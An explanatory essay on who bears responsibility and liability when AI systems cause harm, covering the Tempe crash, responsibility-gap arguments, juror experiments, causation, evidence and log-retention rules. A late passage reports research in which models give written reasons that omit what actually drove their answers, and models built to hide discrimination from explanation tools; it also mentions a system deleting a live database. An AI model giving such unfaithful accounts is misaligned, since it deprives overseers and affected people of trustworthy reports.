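But Uber also meets the conditions of control and knowledge. It knew that drivers looked at their phones, because it had dismissed some for doing so. It also had alternatives, as its later changes show. When it resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had put a second person back in each car, installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second hold, and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles an hour. Some of these changes took engineering work, so Uber could not have made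 them all immediately in March 2018, but it could have hired the second person and checked the video.

Elish's idea therefore explains who escaped blame better than why Vasquez received it. In her paper, published before the final NTSB report, she noted that within days of the crash Tempe's police chief had suggested Uber was probably not at fault, while leaving open charges against the driver. Polk gave no reasons, so nobody outside her office can tell whether she thought Uber had behaved acceptably or only that she could not prove a crime.

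### The responsibility-gap argument

The Tempe case had several candidates for blame. Some philosophers worry about cases that have none. Andreas Matthias set out the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it.
2. She has control only if she can predict, at least in outline, how it will behave.
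3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict how it will behave.
4. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does.

If no person is responsible for a harm and the machine cannot be responsible either, nobody is. Matthias concluded that society must either give up learning machines or live with a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

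Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considered three candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. If it truly makes its own choices, blaming them is also like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander who launched it did not choose the target, and the more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame her. The weapon itself cannot be meaningfully punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

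The argument is weak in the baker's case. The lender's software does not learn in use and gives 571 for the same file every time. The people who chose the cut-off could say exactly what would happen to anyone below it. At Tempe, Uber's engineers may not have been able to predict that the software would mistake Herzberg for a vehicle, but they decided what it would do when it was unsure and how long it would wait before braking.

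### Which premise is wrong?

Many critics argue that control does not require prediction. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even though she could not have said which child it would attack. Marcus Schulzke argued similarly in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers and commanders share responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, because they decide how to build them and under what limits to use them. A commander who cannot predict a weapon's choices knows this when she launches it.

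In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) add that the word "autonomous" makes these decisions easy to overlook. Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step instructions, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by principles it has thought about. When a system deletes a company's live database, a person had given it permission to delete things, but calling the system autonomous seems to explain the event without that decision.

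This reply works well when people were reckless, but it is less convincing when they tested a system thoroughly, took a reasonable risk and had bad luck, since they then seem to have done nothing wrong. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accepted this in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), but rejected Sparrow's premise that a just war needs someone to answer for each death. They thought what mattered was whether the weapon distributes risk fairly among the people it might kill. We already accept that a death caused by a bridge or a medicine can be nobody's fault if the makers met a proper standard. This is harder to accept when an army or a company set the standard for itself.

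Others reject Sparrow's list of candidates for responsibility because it leaves out organisations. If French was right that a company can act and be blamed as a company, Uber can be responsible for what the NTSB called its "inadequate safety culture", even if no manager's part in it was serious. On the same view, the baker can blame the lender for a target that nobody there thought of as a decision about her. A separate difficulty is whether a harm that many people contributed to can be divided among them.

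Sparrow ruled out holding the machine responsible because it cannot suffer, but a company cannot suffer either. A fine may change how the company behaves, but some people will not feel that anyone has been punished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argued that people who have been harmed look for someone who deserves punishment, and may settle on a scapegoat when a machine caused the harm. A society that accepts corporate responsibility in theory could still prosecute the safety driver.

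Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci questioned the idea that there is one gap to close. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) they separated four, some of which existed long before machines could learn:

- A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame for a harm. The lender has no such gap if its manager knew what his target would do.
- A moral accountability gap arises when the people involved cannot explain to one another, or to the person harmed, why something happened. The reviewer could tell the baker only that the score was too low.
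- A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. A welfare office that used the lender's methods would have one.
- An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system do not know that preventing harm is part of their job, or lack the means or motivation to do it. The whole lender has this one.

On this view, a court can find somebody to punish and still leave the other three gaps open. In Tempe, for example, Vasquez's conviction did not explain why Uber had removed the second driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems for "meaningful human control". Such a system must respond to the reasons that matter to people, and at least one person involved in its design or use must understand both what it can do and her own responsibility for its effects. Darapaneni and colleagues judge that a reviewer with three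 hundred cases a day does not meet the second requirement. The lender would have to look for someone more senior who does.

### How people assign blame between a human and a machine

Juries, managers and newspaper readers also assign blame, and experiments suggest that they blame a machine less when a human has made a mistake too. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues described crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, people blamed that one more. When both had made errors, as at Tempe, people blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that if juries set the standards for such cars, manufacturers might face too little pressure to fix the software.

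This agrees with the finding of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people shift responsibility onto the human partner. But people can also shift responsibility onto the AI. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung studied text conversations in which an AI suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, people gave the AI some of the responsibility they would otherwise have given to the other person. This may be because nobody in those conversations had the job of supervising the AI.

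The problem is especially serious for radiologists, because an AI's reading may stay on file as evidence against them. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They varied what these mock jurors heard about an AI. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

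| What the mock jurors heard | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI had found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI had found it, but such findings are often wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| The radiologist had not used AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI had missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI had missed it too, and it rarely misses anything | 34.0% | 56.4% |

When the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that turned out to be right, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher in the brain case and 14 points higher in the cancer case than when no AI was used. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection, since the small differences from the no-AI group could be due to chance. Telling jurors about the AI's false alarms removed all of the increase from disagreement in the brain case but much less of it in the cancer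 case.

An earlier experiment found more protection for doctors who followed an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who received AI advice on a drug dose. People judged the doctor more favourably for following advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. The doctor got no similar benefit from rejecting advice to give an unusual dose and giving the standard one instead.

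Participants in both experiments read short descriptions alone, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue about the case. Still, a radiologist who had read these results would have a reason to report whatever the AI marks, even when she thinks it harmless. Bernstein and colleagues tested only missed diagnoses, so she cannot learn from their figures what jurors would think if she followed a false alarm and a patient had needless surgery. In both kinds of case, she would want the AI's error rates on file before a trial.

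### How large can a penalty for failed oversight be?

If blame tends to land on the wrong person, one alternative is to require whoever sells the oversight to commit to a financial penalty if it fails. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, models how large that penalty can be. The overseer in his model is a firm that provides human backup for an AI, and its contract with a client sets the penalty.

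Clients can check that a firm has assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether that person can still spot an error after months of good outputs. A firm's promise to pay heavily for failures gives clients evidence of this. A firm whose reviewers only click "approve" will lose money on the promise, so only a firm with capable reviewers should be willing to make it.

Suppose the baker's lender hires an outside firm to review refusals, and each wrong one that slips through costs the lender 1,000 euros. Ordinary compensation would be too small, because the lender can't always prove the failure. Let *p* be the chance of proving it in the ordinary case. Let *s* be the part of that chance which disappears because the AI that did the work and the AI used to check it share a model and make the same mistakes. To cover the lender's losses on average, the payment must be at least

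1 / (*p*(1 − *s*))

times the loss. With *p* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.4, the lender can prove 48 percent of failures, so the firm must promise about 2,083 euros for each. The firm must also be able to pay this amount, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

Courts often refuse to enforce penalties that exceed the real loss. Since a 2015 ruling by the UK Supreme Court, English courts have allowed a larger sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer asks what would happen if courts counted keeping human reviewers capable as such an interest. He makes three main assumptions:

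- Firms write the largest penalty a court might accept, which he sets at four times the loss for England, based on a case about default interest. The court enforces either all of it or only ordinary compensation.
- The court accepts the interest only if a promise of this kind would really separate capable firms from the rest, given the multiple that the market expects courts to enforce.
- Cases differ in how easily clients can prove a failure, and proof is never certain.

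The second assumption makes the argument circular, and the circle produces the main result. Let *m* be the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which a promise of that size would work. The average multiple that courts then enforce is

1 + 3*F*(*m*).

If people expect 2, promises work in about 46 percent of Bauer's cases and the average is 2.38, so expectations rise. If they expect 1.5, promises work in about 1 percent of cases and the average is 1.03, so expectations fall. Expectations that start above 1.77 rise to 4, and those that start below it fall to 1, where courts enforce only the actual loss and no promise can show that the oversight is real.

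A firm's ability to pay matters for the same reason. In Bauer's example, if insurers withdrew and firms could pay at most 1.5 times the loss, expectations would fall below the dividing line by the third round of adjustment. Expectations would then keep falling to 1, even if the insurers came back.

A computer has checked the core of the mathematics, so any doubt is about the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human capability as a legitimate interest, and until one does, the ceiling stays at the actual loss. American law has no such test, so the model gives a ceiling of 1 there regardless of what people expect. The stable level at 4 also depends on courts enforcing the full fourfold penalty whenever they accept the interest. If they enforced only the multiple people had expected, that level and the dividing line would disappear, and expectations anywhere within the range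 of Bauer's cases would fall to 1.

Other changes would make the result less bleak. If clients could prove every failure, ordinary compensation would be enough. One authoritative ruling or a new standard contract could raise expectations back above the threshold at once. Firms might also avoid the rule on penalties by making the payment part of the main bargain. The damage would then be little more than the cost of redrafting.

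The model does not support large personal penalties for employees like the baker's reviewer. A promise is informative only if the person making it can pay, and his salary could not cover the cost of many wrong refusals.

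## Why is it hard to tell whose act caused the harm?

Before a court can make anyone pay for a wrong refusal, somebody has to show whose act caused it. In the baker's case, everyone involved could truthfully point to someone else, even though one stray record explains her score and she would have passed without it.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands". In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980), he argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the group as a whole. At the lender, blaming the top would mean blaming a chief executive who has never heard of the baker, while blaming the group would include employees who did their own jobs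 well.

Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she wrote with three colleagues, recounts that she found many hands at four levels. No one person at a company makes all the decisions about its software. Different teams write different parts of it, and some parts come from outside the company. The finished program depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that can also fail. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, decide what the model should predict and select one of many trial versions. They often start with a general-use model trained by another company, which also took many people to build.

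At the baker's lender, the parties could defend themselves as follows.

| Party | What it could truthfully say | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agency | It only supplied a record, and the lender decided what to do with it | The record described another woman's loan |
| Developer | The software calculated the correct score from the data it received | The screen put the bank statements two clicks away from the recommendation |
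| Credit committee | The baker would have cleared the cut-off if her file had been right | The committee never asked how often files are wrong |
| Manager | Nobody told the reviewer to skip the bank statements | The target left 96 seconds a file |
| Reviewer | Nothing on the first screen looked odd, and any colleague with his target would have clicked too | He knew he was approving files he had not read |
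| The lender as a company | An employee with the power to override approved the refusal | The company gave him no time to use that power |

In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues against the second part of the reviewer's defence, that "someone else would have done it". If this excuses the reviewer, it also excuses each of his colleagues, and then nobody is responsible.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. All six parties had a part in the baker not getting her loan, but far fewer had a part in the fact that nobody at the lender compares the records with the bank statements, and the manager is clearly one of them. This doesn't always work, because the damage an organisation does can be greater than the sum of the individual faults. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint people to find and fix faults in how they work. If those people neglect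 the job, it will be clear that they are to blame the next time harm occurs.

### Harm that nobody notices

The baker knows that the lender refused her, but she may not know that software scored her unless the law makes the lender tell her. Some people don't even know that anyone made a decision about them.

*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a summit on AI held by the medical journal JAMA, gives a medical example. A hospital might buy software to schedule its operating rooms, and the new schedule could change how quickly patients get urgent surgery. The hospital's quality figures might then rise or fall without anyone linking the change to the software, because nobody has to evaluate such software or submit it to a regulator. A patient who waited nine days instead of four because of the new schedule would know there had been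 a queue, but not that the software had lengthened the wait.

Some harms show only in totals across many decisions. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 12 percent of creditworthy women and 8 percent of creditworthy men. Anyone with the figures can see the gap, but a woman who was refused cannot tell whether she would still have been refused if the software had wrongly refused women at the same rate as men. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* adds that it is then unclear to whom the lender should answer. It could be every woman who faced the higher risk, or only those who lost a loan because of it.

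Developers can also use a known error rate as an excuse. The same paper describes a hypothetical system for detecting skin cancer that testing suggests will be right 94 percent of the time. As long as it performs that well, its developer can describe each mistake as one of the expected 6 percent. This is reasonable if no one could have done better than 94 percent. But if a more careful developer would have reached 97 percent, half of the mistakes were avoidable, and patients still can't tell which ones.

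### What would have happened otherwise?

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act, a test called but-for causation. By this test, the credit agency's mistake caused the baker to be refused, but so did the reviewer's click and the baker's own decision to apply. Thompson, following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, distinguishes being one of the causes from being the cause that people cite, which depends partly on duty. An oil executive may count as one of the main causes of a spill because he neglected his job, even if he contributed less to it than the workers on the rig did.

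In a negligence claim, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken proper care. This makes it hard to blame the refusal on the lender's hurried reviews. Suppose reviewers with ten minutes a file would catch 40 percent of mixed-up records like the baker's. A careful review would then probably have missed hers too, so she cannot show that the 96-second target caused the refusal. Yet careful review would have prevented the refusal for 40 out of every 100 people in her position.

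The but-for test can also clear everybody. For example, a plumber who should score 640 might lose 25 points to each of three faults. The credit agency reports a late payment that never happened, the developer's software misreads his income, and someone at the lender enters a wrong setting. He scores 565, and the lender refuses him. Correcting any one fault would raise his score only to 590, still below the cut-off of 600, so each party can say that he would have been refused even without its mistake. No single mistake was enough to cause the refusal either, since it would have left him with 615.

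Most people would think that all three helped to cause the refusal. Thompson's version of the test, which he takes from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, leads to the same conclusion. It counts an act as a cause if the act would have been necessary in the absence of other causes that were enough to produce the result. If any one of the three faults in the plumber's case had been absent, each of the other two would have been necessary. English law has its own limited exception for harms to which several careless parties contributed.

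It can be hard to tell who made which mistake. If scores drop one week, the cause could be an update to the developer's application, a new version of the general-purpose model it runs on, or a setting that the lender's staff changed. The cause affects who has to pay. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology, published a statement on liability for AI. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce expects the developer of a narrowly targeted application to be liable more often than the developer of a general-purpose model, who could not foresee every use.

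Claimants' lawyers worry about cases in which the cause of the harm is hard to prove. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), its response to a draft of that statement, describes a fridge that catches fire and burns down a house. The manufacturer can afford experts to show that the fault lay in an AI chip, whose maker is probably abroad. If the fridge was plugged into an extension cord, the owner also has to show that the cord did not start the fire. If the fire followed a software update, the owner has the remains of the fridge but probably no access to the software.

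A human reviewer adds another uncertainty. To blame a bad score for a refusal, the applicant has to show that the reviewer would have decided differently if the score had been right. The baker's reviewer accepts nearly every recommendation, so he would almost certainly have approved her with a score of 640. A conscientious reviewer who also weighed her savings and income might have refused her anyway. It is therefore easier to prove that the software caused a refusal when the reviewer rubber-stamps its recommendations than when he reviews them properly.

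The reviewers at Allegheny County's child-protection hotline were conscientious. They used their own judgement as well as the score, so for any one family, nobody can be sure that a faulty score caused the social worker's visit.

### Six hundred people with a one-in-three chance

Suppose a larger lender wrongly refuses 400 applicants in an ordinary month. Its developer then installs a faulty update, and the next month the lender wrongly refuses 600 out of a similar set of applicants. The update has caused 200 more people to be wrongly refused a loan.

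Each of the 600 may be able to show that her refusal was wrong. But she doesn't know whether she is one of the 200 refused because of the update or one of the 400 whom the lender would have refused anyway. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the update harmed her is one in three. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to prove her claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. So all 600 claims would fail, and the developer would pay nothing for the 200 loans.

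In general, if the number of wrongful refusals after the update is *R* times the number before it, the chance that the update caused any particular one is

(*R* − 1) / *R*.

Here *R* is 1.5, so each person's chance is one third. The chance exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2, so the update would have to cause more than 400 extra refusals before anyone could win on these figures alone. Above that point, the rule lets too many people win. If the total rose to 1,000, each person's chance would be 60 percent and all 1,000 could win, including 400 whom the update had not harmed.

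American courts have faced the same arithmetic in cases about drugs and medical implants. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual on scientific evidence, separates general causation, whether something can cause a disease, from specific causation, whether it caused the disease in a particular person. Studies of groups address general causation. To infer specific causation from them, some courts have asked whether exposure at least doubled the risk. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists several such rulings, including a 2001 case against Baxter Healthcare in which a federal court in New York required a relative risk greater than two.

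The one-in-three figure is also correct only if the update corrected none of the old mistakes. Suppose it corrected 150 of them and made 350 new ones. The total would still be 600, but the update would be responsible for 350 of them, or 58 percent, and every claimant would meet the threshold. The monthly totals can't show which case occurred because they are the same in both.

The chance that the update caused a particular wrongful refusal also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the update mostly misreads the income of self-employed people. Among them, wrongful refusals rise from 60 to 240, while among everyone else they rise from 340 to 360. A wrongly refused self-employed applicant like the baker would then have a 75 percent chance of having been refused because of the update, while a wrongly refused employee would have a chance of less than 6 percent. A claimant who can find the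 right group may win a case that she would have lost on the overall figures.

Harm is easier to trace in software than in disease in one respect. Although nobody can rerun a patient's life without the drug, a lender can run the old version of its software on the same 600 files and see which 200 recommendations change. The lender's test only works if somebody has kept the old version and the data, and a claimant can get access to them.

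### When the patient's doctor used AI

Most of these difficulties occur together in hospitals. In a short passage on liability, Angus and colleagues ask whether it should rest with the health professional, the health system or the developer, and note that there is little case law so far. They add that a doctor could also be liable for not using a tool once its benefits are well established.

Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, who co-wrote the report, said in an interview for The Guardian's *AI could make it harder to establish blame for medical failings* (2025) that patients could struggle to show a fault in the design or use of an AI product, partly because they may not be able to find out how it works.

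Cohen also worried that a patient who blames a model's design might have to propose a reasonable alternative, as many American states require when someone claims that a product is badly designed. This is easier for a ladder than for a model that reads scans. A more sensitive model might have found the patient's tumour, but it would also have raised more false alarms and led to biopsies for healthy people. To show that the alternative was better overall, the patient would need test results from thousands of other patients.

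Faults that arise when a tool is in use are also hard to trace. The report by Angus and colleagues stresses that a tool's effects depend heavily on its interface, the training of the people using it and the setting. If a doctor misses a warning, the developer may have displayed it badly, the hospital may have trained her badly, or she may have been careless. Hospitals often cannot tell which of these happened. The report quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinics.

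Even a patient who shows that the care was bad may be unable to prove that the AI caused the poor outcome. Cohen pointed out that the defendants may also blame each other, and may already have agreed by contract who bears the loss. For example, a hospital might have promised to reimburse the developer for any damages. The patient can usually still sue either of them, but the promise can determine who ultimately pays, and she may not know it exists.

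The doctor who used a faulty tool is easy to identify. A British report quoted in The Guardian (2026) warns that, under current product-liability rules, patients might sue the clinicians who used the tool, and courts might hold those clinicians "wholly liable".

Michelle Mello of Stanford Law School, who also co-wrote the JAMA report, was more optimistic. The Guardian quotes her as saying that courts are well equipped to resolve these questions. But she worried that this takes time, that early rulings will be inconsistent, and that the uncertainty raises costs for everyone who develops or adopts AI.

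### Can an accident speak for itself?

Other lawyers think people exaggerate the problem of opacity, meaning that nobody can follow how a system reached its output. Lior (2024) argued in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* that existing law is flexible enough to cope. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, from which a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the data inside the car.

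Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Courts traditionally allow it when that kind of accident rarely happens without carelessness, the defendant controlled whatever caused it, and the victim did not contribute. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, she does not have to explain how it got loose.

Casey (2020) argues similarly in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that a claimant harmed by a robot can prove fault through circumstantial evidence, without finding the faulty line of code, and that modern machines record their accidents in great detail. Such records, for example, allowed a second-by-second account of the Tempe crash.

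The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is also fairly unconcerned. It accepts that opacity can make causation hard to prove but says the difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other areas (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, 2026). The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers replied to the draft that nobody knows whether courts will treat AI like those other areas. Until courts do, a law firm that accepts such a case takes a large risk, and many injured people may not find a lawyer. The risk would rarely be worth taking for a smaller loss like the baker's. If the refusal means she pays 10 percent interest instead of 7 on a three-year loan, it costs her about 750 euros.

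Lior is right about the red light. The inference works best for sudden, visible accidents in which one company controlled the machine, such as a warehouse robot driving into a wall or a delivery drone dropping on a parked car. It can also work for some administrative errors. If a welfare office demands repayment of benefits for a month in which the recipient was already dead, people can tell that something went wrong without seeing the code.

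It is harder to tell whose act caused the harm when control is shared. In the Tempe collision, both the software and the safety driver were supposed to be watching the road, so no one could tell from the collision alone whether the software, the driver, or both had failed.

Harm is hardly evidence of fault when it looks like an ordinary result. Careful lenders refuse loans every day, careful radiologists miss some tumours, and careful employers reject most applicants. The refusal of the baker's loan is therefore no evidence of fault. The "recent default" on her file is evidence, once she learns of it and can show that the loan was never hers, but an applicant with a badly calculated score would have no such clue.

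The inference also wouldn't help the 600 people in the faulty update case. Even if the developer admitted carelessness, each person would still have to prove that she was denied the loan because of the update, and the monthly totals would still put the chance of that at one in three.

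## What evidence would prove error or negligence, and who holds it?

The baker's case depends on old records, as does tracing wrongful refusals to a faulty update. Reconstructing the lender's refusal requires the decision record: what went into the software, which version ran, what it produced, and what the reviewer saw and did. To show that anyone was careless, she also needs documents about how the lender worked before her application arrived.

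| Item | What it can prove | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | The stray default went into her score | Lender and credit agency | The agency corrects the file and overwrites the old one |
| Software version and settings | Which rules and which cut-off applied that day | Developer for the version, lender for the cut-off | An update replaces them |
| Output | The score, recommendation and reason at the time | Lender, or the developer if it runs the software | The log expires |
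| What the reviewer saw | Whether he could have spotted the mistake | Often nobody | The developer redesigns the screen |
| How long he looked, and at what | Whether he considered the evidence | Lender, if it logs clicks | The lender keeps activity logs for only a few weeks |
| What he changed | Whether he used his own judgement, here and in other files | Lender | The system stores only the final decision |
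| His instructions and targets | Whether the lender left time for real review | Lender | The manager gave them orally, or has left |
| Earlier complaints | The lender or agency knew that files get mixed up | Lender, credit agency, regulator | Staff file each one under the customer's name and nobody counts them |
| Test results | Which errors the developer or lender knew about | Developer and lender | A contract keeps them confidential, or a team deletes failed trials |

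The baker holds none of these. She has the refusal letter and her own bank statements.

Evidence of what the reviewer saw on screen is easy to overlook. Most software builds a page when somebody opens it and doesn't save a copy. If the developer moves the bank statements to the front page in March, nobody may be able to show in June that they were two screens away in January. Records can also be wrong, as the British Post Office's accounting data were, so an expert may have to test the system's logging as well as its scoring.

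### A wrong output does not prove carelessness

Once she knows about the default, the baker can prove the error fairly easily. The bank that made the loan can confirm that it lent the money to another woman, and without that debt the lender's own software scores the baker at 640. But careful organisations make mistakes too, so the error does not show that anyone was negligent.

To prove negligence, the applicant has to show what a careful lender would have known and done. Suppose 31 applicants complained in the previous year that their files contained someone else's debts. If the manager had seen a summary of these complaints, and comparing dates of birth would have exposed most of the mix-ups, the lender ignored a known problem that was easy to reduce. If the complaints went only to the credit agency, the same documents would be evidence against the agency and would help the lender. If hers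 was the first such complaint in ten years, there may be nobody to blame for the wrong output.

A complaint that arrived a week after the lender refused her cannot show what the lender knew when it made that decision. American courts generally refuse to treat a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to fix things. If the lender began comparing dates of birth a month after refusing her, she could use this only for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the lender that the check was not feasible.

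A reviewer can also be careless and still reach the right result. If he spent four seconds on the next file and the refusal happened to be right, he was as careless as he was with the baker's file, but nobody was wrongly refused a loan. The baker can still use his other files as evidence, because a month of four-second approvals would show that her case was normal at this lender.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

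The lender's software gives the same score whenever the same version processes the same file with the same settings. By the time the baker complains, the version, the file or both may have changed. Suppose the developer has updated the software and the credit agency has removed the stray default. An expert with access to everything might get these scores:

| | File with the stray default | Corrected file |
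|---|---|---|
| Version used in January | 571 | 640 |
| Current version | 604 | 652 |

If the lender reruns her application today, it gets 652, and the refusal looks inexplicable. If it uses the old file with the current version, it gets 604, which would have been enough for the loan, so the default seems not to have mattered. Only the January version with the January file reproduces 571. The expert can then change one thing at a time and see that the default lowered her score by 69 points.

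Companies often keep too few records to prove error or negligence. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov, explains that businesses commonly log what goes into an outside AI service and what comes out, but often leave out the model version, the instructions given to the model, the documents it retrieved and the thresholds applied afterwards. The supplier may also update or replace the model without the business doing anything, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

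Some AI systems give different answers to the same request. Language models usually pick each word partly at random. Switching off the randomness does not always make the answers repeatable, because a supplier processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the computer rounds its sums. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A lender could therefore make its decisions repeatable by accepting slower processing, but it would have to do so before anyone complained.

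Without that, rerunning the file only shows what the system tends to do. If a language model recommends refusal in 70 of 100 reruns, the baker learns that a refusal was likely, but only a stored copy of the output can show her what the model wrote on the day.

### Can an explanation written later be trusted?

The lender's software gave "recent default" as its reason. If the software is a scorecard that adds and subtracts points, such a reason can be exact. Other models combine facts in ways that make their effects harder to separate. Suppose a model takes off 40 points only when an applicant is both self-employed and new to the bank. Changing either fact restores all 40. An explanation could attribute the whole loss to self-employment or to being a new customer. The popular Shapley method, which borrows a rule for sharing winnings among players, would attribute 20 points to each. All three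 explanations add up to 40 points, so a lender could pick whichever sounded best in court.

Some explanation methods can also be fooled. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues tested two common methods that feed a model many altered versions of a case and track how the output changes. The altered cases often look unlike any real person's file, so the researchers built models that could recognise them. These models discriminated by race or sex against real people but used a harmless factor for the altered cases, and the explanations often pointed to the harmless factor. A company would have to set this up deliberately, and few lenders are likely to, but a court that relied only on the explanation could miss the discrimination.

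When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, its reply is newly generated text and may have little to do with what produced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, including when it was wrong, and defended it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

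The reviewer is not a much better witness. If a lawyer asks him eight months later why he approved the refusal, he will have to recall one file from before the roughly 50,000 he has handled since. He may honestly describe how he usually works, or how he thinks he should, rather than what he did in this case.

An explanation made afterwards is still useful as a guess that someone can test. If the lender says the default was decisive, an expert can rerun the January version without it, but only if the lender kept that version.

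### How long must anyone keep the records?

The EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build logging into it, and requires both developer and deployer to keep the logs they control. Colorado instead requires both to keep the records they need to show that they followed its law. Neither law's retention period was designed to match the time people have to sue.

| Rule | What it covers | Period |
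|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | The system's lifetime, but with no rule on keeping each log |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs under the developer's control | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Logs under the deployer's control | At least six months |
| Colorado | Developer's and deployer's records of compliance | At least three years |
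| German time limit | Most ordinary claims | Three years from the end of the year in which the claimant learned, or should have learned, of the claim, usually up to ten years in total |
| English time limit | Most contract and negligence claims | Six years, or three for personal injury |
| Colorado time limit | Most negligence claims | Two years |

Suppose the AI Act's duties apply to the lender's software, the developer runs it on its own computers, and the lender refuses the baker on 10 January 2028. The developer deletes its logs six months later, in July. In March 2029 the baker checks her credit file for the first time and finds the stray default. Under the ordinary German time limit, she can sue until 31 December 2032, but the logs were deleted eight months before she learned that she might have a claim.

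The deletion may well be lawful. But Article 19, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and a court could decide that six months is too short for credit decisions. The developer would reply that six months is the only figure in the article.

The lender may have to keep its logs longer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, financial institutions covered by EU rules on their internal governance must keep the logs with the documents those rules require. A phone company that uses AI to check customers' credit would normally have to keep its logs for only six months.

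Many older systems fall outside these duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, a system already in use before those rules start is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender that installs its scoring software in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never have to keep logs under the Act. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The amendment also gives the EU's AI Office five years to penalise infringements in the systems it supervises directly, so it too could open a case after the logs are gone.

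Colorado's three-year record retention period is longer than its usual time limit for negligence claims, which is better for claimants. But the state requires records that demonstrate compliance, and these may not be enough to reconstruct a decision. The bill as introduced gave version identifiers and lists of changes as examples of such records, and did not mention what the reviewer saw on screen or how long he spent on a file.

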